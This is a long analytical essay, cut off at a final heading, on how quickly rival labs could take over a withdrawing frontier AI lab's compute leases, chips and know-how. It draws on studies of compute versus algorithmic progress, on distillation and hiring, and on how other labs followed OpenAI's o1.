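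Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because his lab "had already moved training to Colossus 2", as quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX told its investors that it was earning money from unused capacity. But Bloomberg found that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The problems were delays in connecting Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, ageing network equipment, and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. These accounts are compatible, because a company that struggles to train on an old site has good reason to move training to a new one and rent out the old one.

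These problems matter much more for training than for inference. When a lab trains one model on many thousands of chips, all the chips must finish a step and exchange results before any can start the next. A distance of 10 miles adds about 80 microseconds to each message, even through perfect fibre, and old network equipment adds more. Mixing chips of different speeds also causes delays. If half the chips need one second for their share of a step and the other half need two, every step takes two seconds and the faster chips are idle half the time. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they have to write and test the software to do it.

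For inference, a lab runs many separate copies of a finished model, each on a fairly small group of chips. The copies don't need to exchange results, so one group can be old chips and another new ones, and the distance between them hardly matters. Anthropic could therefore use Colossus 1 for inference almost at once and largely avoid the problems SpaceX had met. The lease is good evidence that a rival can serve customers from another lab's data centre within a month, but weak evidence about how soon it could train models there.

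Rather than train on the chips it takes over, a rival could use them to serve customers and free its own best-connected clusters for research. Suppose it serves customers on 200,000 chips that are also suitable for training. If it gets 200,000 older chips with the same inference capacity from a departed lab, it can move the customers to those and use all 200,000 of its better chips for research. This works only while the rival has customers to move, and a lab that already keeps its best chips for research would gain less.

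Colossus 1 was also unusually easy to hand over, because the site was already running and SpaceX, which had moved its main work elsewhere, wanted a tenant. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice and wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have had its chips back by early November if Anthropic had left in the summer. By October, though, the companies had agreed to a much larger deal, worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, and had postponed the earliest notice dates to 2027.

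### Moving software between chips

Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia chips, so it didn't have to learn a new type of hardware when it moved into Colossus 1. A rival taking over all of Anthropic's capacity would have a harder job, because Anthropic trains and runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and also uses AMD chips. Anthropic built software that decides which work to run on which chips, and told investors that this took "years of significant investment". A rival that got the hardware through its owners wouldn't get that software.

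Engineers moving a training program to another type of chip start with the new chip's own compiler, the software that translates the model's mathematical operations into instructions for the hardware. A standard model may run fairly soon, but often slowly. They then rewrite the most heavily used pieces of code, called kernels, to suit the new chip's memory and arithmetic units. They also divide the model among the chips differently, because TPU and Nvidia clusters connect their chips in different patterns. Finally, they check that small differences in rounding don't spoil a long training run, first on a small model and then on larger ones.

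Rivals would therefore value the same chips differently. Google designs TPUs and trains its own models on them, so DeepMind could use Anthropic's TPUs with little extra work. SpaceXAI could use Nvidia chips just as easily. It would be harder to find another lab to take Amazon's Trainium chips, because a lab would need good software to use them at scale. Amazon might find it easier to keep them for its own models or for customers with less demanding work.

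The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower responses. At the original price, that is between two and a half and four months' rent. The estimate is also a rough guide to the costs of a lab moving in, which would have to do much of the same engineering.

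A rival could probably start serving customers on a familiar type of chip within days to a month, as Anthropic did. Training on a familiar type might take one to three months, since the rival would have to test the network, copy over its data and find faulty machines before starting a long run. On an unfamiliar type, four to twelve months seems reasonable. These are guesses, and the longer ones may be too high now that AI agents do much of the coding at the leading labs. Agents are well suited to rewriting kernels because they can test automatically whether the new version is correct and how fast it runs.

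### Who would want the chips

SpaceX made the most direct claim about demand in June 2026, when it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the Anthropic agreements ended. It had a reason to say so, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic and so it didn't have to publish the contracts.

The prices support the same conclusion. At $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, Anthropic was paying around $5.30 per chip per hour. Some of those chips were newer and faster than an H100, but even if each one counted as two H100s, the price would have been about $2.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Long-term rental probably cost about $1.70 to $2.10 at the time, so Anthropic apparently accepted a higher price to get many chips quickly without a long commitment.

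Google also rents from SpaceX, although it makes its own chips. It pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, and Musk says it wants more compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If that sum pays for the 110,000 chips Google agreed to rent from October, each chip costs about $8,400 a month, more than twice Anthropic's original price. Newer chips could explain much of the difference. Google, a frontier lab with a very large fleet of its own, was still willing to pay a competitor for more chips.

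By December, some AI startups may have rented more servers than they needed, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. This suggests that the shortage was easing for some buyers and that subletting works in practice. But a startup's spare servers may be too few or too scattered for a frontier lab to train on, and frontier labs would probably still have competed for tens of thousands of linked chips in one building. If demand did weaken, rivals would get a departed lab's chips more cheaply, though suppliers would be less willing to let the lab out of its contracts.

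When Microsoft pulled back from data centres in the US and Europe, large competitors were ready to take leases it no longer wanted. In March 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that over the previous six months Microsoft had given up projects with about 2 gigawatts of planned capacity. They found that Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the US. The case differs from a lab's withdrawal because Microsoft was only slowing its expansion, and much of what it gave up was still unbuilt.

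### Taking over a place in the queue

Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so a rival that took over an order due in three months would get chips about a year sooner than if it placed a new order. Since Anthropic often secures the building before it commits to the chips, a rival might also be able to put its preferred type of chip in an unfinished site.

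A rival that took over an order for chips could use them only if the site had electricity. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent computing capacity from the British company Nscale at a planned data centre in Loughton, near London. The site was meant to open in early 2027 with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips and 50 megawatts of capacity, possibly growing to 90. Grid officials then told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s (Patrizio, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026). Microsoft confirmed in October 2026 that it had pulled out (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions*, 2026).

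A rival that took Microsoft's place at Loughton would have had to wait several years to use the site. Nscale said it was looking for other sources of power, which might shorten the wait, but the site had no working capacity to take over. An estimate of the capacity rivals could take over from a departing lab within months would have to exclude sites like this one.

The companies building the sites could also fail. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, which are worth more than $103 billion. If Anthropic withdrew, Nscale could lose a large part of its expected income while it was still raising money to build. Some of Anthropic's dedicated power arrangements run for 20 years, compared with five for its Broadcom chip leases, so the owner of a new gas plant would need a replacement tenant prepared to pay for several generations of chips. A rich rival such as Google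 could step in, but it would have to negotiate with the builder, the lenders and the power company, and construction might stop in the meantime.

### How many months it would take

The ranges below are rough estimates, counted from a withdrawal by Anthropic in early December 2026. They assume that rivals want the chips and already use chips of that type. Training on an unfamiliar type would add perhaps three to nine months.

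| What the lab does | Months until rivals can serve customers on its chips | Months until rivals can train on its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closes and releases its contracts | 1–3 | 2–5 |
| Sells itself to a rival | 2–12 | 2–12 |
| Goes bankrupt | 3–12 | 4–15 |
| Turns all its compute to safety research | 4–7 for SpaceX's chips, if SpaceX ends the leases; about two years or more for the rest | 5–9 for SpaceX's chips; about two years or more for the rest |
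| Stops training but keeps selling its models | 4–7 for SpaceX's chips, if SpaceX ends the leases; no set date for the rest | 5–9 for SpaceX's chips; no set date for the rest |

A closure is quickest because every supplier would want a new tenant and could agree to an early release without waiting for notice periods to end. The time needed for a sale varies widely because of competition law. US authorities normally get at least 30 days to review a large merger, and a full investigation often takes about a year. After the sale, the buyer would have the lab's software and staff as well as its contracts, so it could continue training without moving anything. If SpaceX kept its agreements going, a lab that stopped training but still had enough revenue could keep nearly all of its hardware from rivals indefinitely.

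Even a short handover could set rivals back at first. In the earlier example, the lab has 3 million chips, 1 million of them serving customers. If all of the customers leave at once and the chips arrive two months later, rivals have 1 million fewer chips for research during those two months and 2 million more afterwards. They make up the lost research compute by the end of the third month. If only half of the lab's chips reach them, they gain only 500,000 chips for research and don't make up the loss until the end of the sixth month.

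## How much of a lab's lead comes from ideas it keeps to itself

A rival that took over a departed lab's chips would still lack the lab's unpublished methods. How much that would matter depends on whether the lab had been ahead because of those methods or mainly because it had more chips.

Researchers usually trace a language model's capability to three sources: the compute used to train it, methods the whole field shares, and methods one company keeps to itself. Only the private methods can disappear if that company withdraws.

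Researchers generally compare ideas with chips by measuring both in compute. If an old training method takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a new one takes 10²⁴, switching to the new method is equivalent to tripling the compute.

### The MIT study of 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure all three sources at once. They gathered data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data.

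They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts a model's score from its compute, release period and developer. The period effect is the same for every developer, so it represents shared progress. The developer effect is the same for all of a company's models and covers the company's data and engineering as well as its algorithms. The part of a score that the equation can't predict is specific to the individual model.

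The equation uses log-odds, a scale on which a score of 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Ten times as much compute raises a model's log-odds by 0.79. With compute held equal, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher on this scale than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). That is 0.88 of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so shared progress made each operation about 7.5 times (10^0.88) as productive in under two years.

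Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which divides credit among overlapping explanations, to explain the differences between models. Compute and developer overlap because companies with a lot of compute often have good methods too. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, the developer alone explains 30%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters the equation first and 20 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 30. The developer adds 30 if it enters first and 10 if it enters second, so its share is 20.

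Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, and the equation left 47% unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45%. Shared progress explained 3% to 10%, depending on the models included. Developer effects explained 14% to 34%, though the summary of the main findings gives 14% to 18%.

They also looked separately at how the best models improved and how small models caught up with an older standard. The contributions below are in log-odds and don't add up exactly because of rounding.

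| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, corrected for guessing | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | Up about 5,000-fold | Down about 50-fold |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
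| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last. Below the frontier, private and shared methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold saving. They conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute. This would mean that rivals with enough chips could manage without most of a departed lab's secrets.

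### Weak points in the data

The frontier result depends heavily on compute figures that the labs have never published. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they describe as very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If the true number were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which would still be most of the total.

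They repeated the analysis without those estimates, which left DeepSeek V3 as the best model, and still found that compute contributed the most. But their figure for DeepSeek V3's training compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, matches what the formula gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took closer to 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the regression's rate, that correction would cut compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

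Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning. By 2026, however, the frontier models were reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

The gap between frontier labs matters most for a withdrawal, but the regression provides little information about it. The coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic about 9 times, xAI about 13 times and Google about 6 times. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. The largest gap among these four labs, between xAI and Google, is a factor of about 2 in the full sample and nearly 7 among the major developers' larger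 models. There are too few models per lab to tell which lab had the best methods.

The labels "shared" and "private" are also imprecise. If every lab found a different trick of equal value and kept it secret, the regression would count the gains as shared progress. If one lab found a trick halfway through the period, the regression would attribute much of the gain to that lab's later models individually rather than to the lab. Individual models differ widely even within one company. After adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

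### How quickly methods improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a larger role for methods. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had no test in common. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

To separate methods from compute, they next used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had applied the same training recipe at several sizes within each family. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). After they allowed for compute, frontier models were still improving by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power of 1.77 is about 6, so the training compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold each year.

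The frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55 units a year, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of that advance. That share is much larger than in the MIT study, partly because Ho and colleagues included reasoning models. But "methods" here includes better data and both shared and private methods, so the sixfold rate doesn't measure what one lab knows and others don't.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly improvement and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. (The rate for followers reaching a level that someone else has already reached is a different quantity and may be much higher; MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60.)

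### Ideas that are worth more at larger scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with an estimate from an earlier study, also led by Anson Ho, that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the ideas responsible.

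Researchers replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text with the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the modern components together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because some of their effects overlapped.

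They suggest this is because a few innovations are scale-dependent, so their benefit grows with training compute. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend gave an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

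Between those two years, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew more than fourfold because developers trained larger models, not because anyone improved the Transformer. Anyone measuring efficiency against an old baseline would count that growth as algorithmic progress, even though it came from using more compute.

Another scale-dependent change was the "Chinchilla" rule of training on more data for a given model size, which gave about a 3.7-fold improvement by 2023. Together, this rule and the Transformer account for about 1,300-fold of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Because the factors multiply, they compare logarithms, which puts the two innovations' share at 88%.

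Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, so rivals could still use both innovations if a lab withdrew. But Gundlach and colleagues could study only ideas known outside the labs, and their data stop in 2023. A lab could now have an equally important idea that it hasn't published, and their method would miss it.

Their experiments were also tiny. The largest model had 29 million parameters, so applying the results to the training runs of 2023 requires a very long extrapolation. When they varied the key trend by 25% in either direction, the two innovations kept a majority share, but the exact multipliers could change a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many innovations depend on scale but thinks this barely distorts the labs' own figures, because the labs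 probably measure progress every few months.

If a secret method helps mainly at large scale, a rival with few chips would gain little from it. The method could also be harder to rediscover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries it in a large run.

### What people count as an idea

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that popular figures for algorithmic progress combine several different things. He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved only about tenfold since the Transformer, or roughly 30% a year. He puts other improvements into separate groups: techniques for handling long texts, engineering that makes a program run well on particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reasoning training that create new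 abilities and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

Byrnes uses this list to question Amodei's 2025 guess that methods were improving about fourfold a year. That rate would produce about a 16,000-fold improvement over seven years. One reader objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's account still implies at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes suspects some double-counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and communication delays reduce their speed from 60% of the theoretical maximum to 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, while also counting all the new chips at 60%, counts the same improvement twice.

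Figures that a commenter collected support him on this point. Large training runs used 46% of their chips' theoretical speed at Google in 2022, around 40% at Meta in 2024 and 39% at Meta in 2025. Most of the engineers' work went into maintaining efficiency as clusters grew. A rival would lose little if this kind of knowledge vanished, since its own engineers have already solved the same problems on its own machines.

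The commenter disagreed with Byrnes about the core algorithm and listed more than a dozen methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the methods came after the period the team had set out to explain. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, raised his estimate in response. He also reports that Ho mostly endorsed Gundlach's argument but shared the worry that the experiments were too small.

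Data may be the largest part of the advantage a lab keeps to itself. The same commenter compared DeepMind's Gopher model, from 2021, with two families of openly released models from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained it on about 20 times as much text from books, probably from Google's scans. Whether the reason was data or technique, the outside teams lacked something that reduced the compute needed about tenfold. If it was mainly the books, a departing lab could sell that data much more easily than its researchers' judgement.

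Some of what looks like know-how is uncounted compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used to take 90% to 99% of all training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs), synthetic data generation, and reasoning training, which simple counts often leave out.

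Some of the small models in the MIT study depended on larger ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The study's figure for Minitron matches the compute used in that last step alone. Microsoft, which had nearly the highest efficiency in the study at about 60 times that of a small developer, trained its small Phi models largely on text that bigger models had written. A rival that learned the technique could not get the same compute savings without a strong model of its own.

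### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

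Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, so a Claude model at that limit three years later would have used only about five times as much. At the sixfold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues, methods would have improved about 216-fold in those three years. On a logarithmic scale, methods would then account for 77% of the combined gain. If methods improved only threefold a year, their share would still be about two-thirds. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar rough figure, perhaps 60% to 80%.

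The limit may not apply to Anthropic's best models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that it covers all stages of training, but Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guesses that Claude Fable, Anthropic's top line, needed more compute than the limit, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first version. He also guesses that improvements to pretraining during 2026 were worth about a factor of three. If he is right, a lab without those improvements would still need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match that model, compared with 10²⁶ for a lab that had them.

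Kaplan also published measurements of Anthropic's pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first major reasoning model, o1, also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

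The MIT study treats GPT-4.5 as the frontier in early 2025, but that model was already behind o1, which the main analysis left out. Ending the sample with o1 would have given methods more of the credit. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's own loss figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, so he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to what happens after pretraining.

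Those methods didn't reach every lab at once. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist, a blogger, suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have caused both accelerations, though many people attribute Anthropic's to AI coding agents instead. If nostalgebraist is right, one kind of know-how moved the lead from one lab to another while pretraining hardly changed.

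None of these figures shows how much of Anthropic's progress is private. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but he acknowledged that it can't see their data (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The company has blacked out parts of its own reports. It also removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers.

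### How the findings fit together

Kaplan's statements about compute can seem contradictory unless the reader separates the compute used to train a finished model from the compute a lab uses to work out how to train it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and a lab gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the roughly 0.72 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was probably using for research at the end of 2025 could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Training ten models a year with that much compute each would take about 40 days, leaving the rest of the year for experiments, failed runs and generating data.

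A lab can need enormous amounts of compute to find its methods and fairly little to apply them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute eventually slows the improvement in methods too. A study that counts only the compute used in the final training run would credit ideas for gains the lab made by running thousands of experiments.

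The studies also cover different years and models. Mertens and colleagues explain a period in which the best conventional models used vastly more compute than before, while Kaplan describes one in which reinforcement learning and better recipes contributed more to progress. Compute could easily have driven most progress at the frontier up to 2024, and methods most of it afterwards. Ho and colleagues find a smaller share for compute, which fits this explanation because their data include the first reasoning models.

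Gundlach's result also means that the split between compute and ideas depends partly on how the gains are counted. If a method gives a 77-fold gain in a small run and a 352-fold gain in a large one, the additional gain requires both the method and the chips. A lab's lead may therefore depend on having both secret methods and large clusters, even if each has only a modest effect when researchers measure it separately.

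### From an efficiency gap to months

The figures from Ho and colleagues give a rough way to convert a private advantage into time. Suppose two labs have the same compute and public methods, but the leader's private methods make it three times as efficient. On their scale, the leader is ahead by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.185 units. A runner-up improving by 0.55 units a year would close that gap in about four months. The ranges in the table come from using the lowest and highest values among the three Llama families.

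| Leader's private advantage | Months for the runner-up to reach the leader's present level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 | 1.8–3.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.0 | 2.9–4.8 |
| 10-fold | 8.4 | 6.0–10.0 |

A two- to threefold advantage seems a reasonable guess for one frontier lab over another. The MIT study's full sample shows gaps of up to about twofold, and Nesov guesses that a single year's improvements give a factor of three. Private ideas would then account for two and a half to four months of a six-month lead, and the leader's extra compute would have to account for most of the rest. The tenfold gap between Gopher and the open models is probably closer to the gap between a frontier lab and a team outside the industry. All of these times would be about a fifth shorter at the faster pace that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024.

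The conversion doesn't work for methods that extra compute can't replace. OpenAI tried to get further with GPT-4.5 through much larger pretraining, but the model still scored below o1. A rival that didn't know how to do reasoning training in 2024 might not have matched o1 with any number of chips, so its delay would have depended on how soon it learned the method.

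## How fast rivals could recover the lost knowledge

What a departed lab does with its records would partly determine how soon rivals could learn its methods. These records are mainly code, training data, notes on experiments, and model weights (the numbers a model ends up with after training). They are easy to copy, so the lab could sell them to one rival or license them to several. It could also lock them away or delete them. Whatever the lab chose, its staff would keep what they had learned.

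Locking the records away wouldn't give the lab lasting control of its ideas. Under US trade secret law, researchers who change jobs can't take code or documents, but they can use their general skill and experience. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Rivals may also work out a secret method for themselves.

A lab that withdrew because it thought its technology was dangerous would have good reason not to sell its code and weights, but its creditors might disagree. If the lab rented its chips, the code and weights would be among the few valuable things it owned, and in a bankruptcy creditors would want a good price for them. If the lab had deleted them beforehand, the creditors might sue.

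### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Sometimes another company already has a licence to the lab's technology. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft's customers needn't worry even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft could continue the work itself. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," he said.

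This claim rested on a long-term agreement that came with Microsoft's investment, which Swisher put at $13 billion. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he had described the agreement as giving "full access to everything we need" for Microsoft's product plans. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and the intellectual property behind them, and already ran the models in its own data centres. The licence excluded any future system that OpenAI's board judged to be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

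Microsoft's licence didn't include OpenAI's staff. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and Nadella told Swisher that he hadn't wanted the team "to get splintered". Altman returned to OpenAI within days, so nobody found out how well Microsoft would have managed with the rights and only some of the people.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. A company with both kinds of rights could replace much of a departed lab's knowledge almost at once. A company with rights only to the models could keep serving customers but might struggle to build the next generation.

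### Publication

Publication makes a method available to every rival at once, but often after a delay. DeepMind showed in November 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than any earlier program. It published the full method on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months later. A lab that withdrew for safety reasons might never publish its remaining methods, although its former staff could describe similar ideas in later papers.

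Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. That may be an overestimate for the largest labs, since Anthropic's research chips could do the arithmetic for most of its 2026 models within about four days each. But reinforcement learning takes many steps that must run one after another, and a lab usually tests a method on small models before risking a large run.

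### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival train a model on another model's answers without knowing how the lab made the original. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, distilled its own reasoning model, R1, using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. Training a 32-billion-parameter model once on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which 1,000 H100s could do in about half an hour.

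Collecting a model's answers can take longer than training on them. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with it, which might come to 100 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost $2.5 million, a trivial sum for a frontier lab.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capability several-fold. It works less well for small models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse on other tasks. A follower that wants reliable reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

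If the departed lab takes its models offline, rivals can keep training on the answers they have already collected, but they can't collect new ones for problems they hadn't thought of before the shutdown. A month's notice of the closure would give them time to collect more. If the lab kept selling its models, distillation could continue, but rivals would have less to learn as their own models caught up.

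Distillation also can't reach anything the lab never released, such as the internal versions of Claude that Anthropic uses in its own research.

### Hiring

Researchers can pass on ideas that their lab never published or released. If a lab closed, its largest rivals would probably hire many of its best staff. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But some staff would refuse to work for a rival, particularly if they had supported the withdrawal, and others might retire on their shares.

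A new employee can explain an idea in an afternoon, but a new team may take much longer to produce a model. Meta recruited many researchers from other labs for its Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. By early April 2026, around nine months later, it still hadn't released its next-generation model. Meta was reorganising while hiring people from many places, so a rival that hired a whole team from a departed lab could be faster.

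### How other labs followed OpenAI's o1

A product often helps rivals most by proving that a method works. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1 by letting the model attempt problems at length and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made the model hard to distil, but showed that scores rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Other labs then released their own reasoning models.

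| Lab | First public reasoning model | Release date | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek released the full R1 model in January 2025, with a paper describing its method. Any lab could therefore read about a working method roughly four months after OpenAI's o1 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, so DeepSeek may also have spent much less than OpenAI.

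Release dates probably overstate how long rivals took to learn the method. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had a working version within about two weeks of the announcement, although Anthropic was the last lab in the table to release one. If that is true, most of the five months went into turning a working method into a product.

But the dates also leave out OpenAI's head start. In November 2023, journalists reported that OpenAI had made a reasoning breakthrough called Q*, which many people later connected with o1. For the next ten months other labs had only rumours, and none released a comparable model. OpenAI was still developing the method for at least part of that time, so not all of the ten months were a delay for its rivals.

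Suppose OpenAI had withdrawn in the summer of 2024 without releasing o1. Other labs already knew some of what they needed to build a similar model. DeepSeek had described its reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, and many researchers were trying similar ideas. But the labs would have had to spend heavily on one of these ideas without knowing that it would work. That might have delayed them by six months, or by a year or two. One case can't establish how fast rivals would recover lost knowledge, particularly when it is hypothetical, since OpenAI did release o1.

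AlphaFold 2 is a slower example of such a recovery. A small academic team knew the system's general design but not its exact architecture or training tricks. The team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, the same day DeepMind published the full method. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, though it probably used about half the compute. So a team with far fewer resources than a frontier lab recovered much, but not all, of a breakthrough in under eight months.

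### A test of rediscovery

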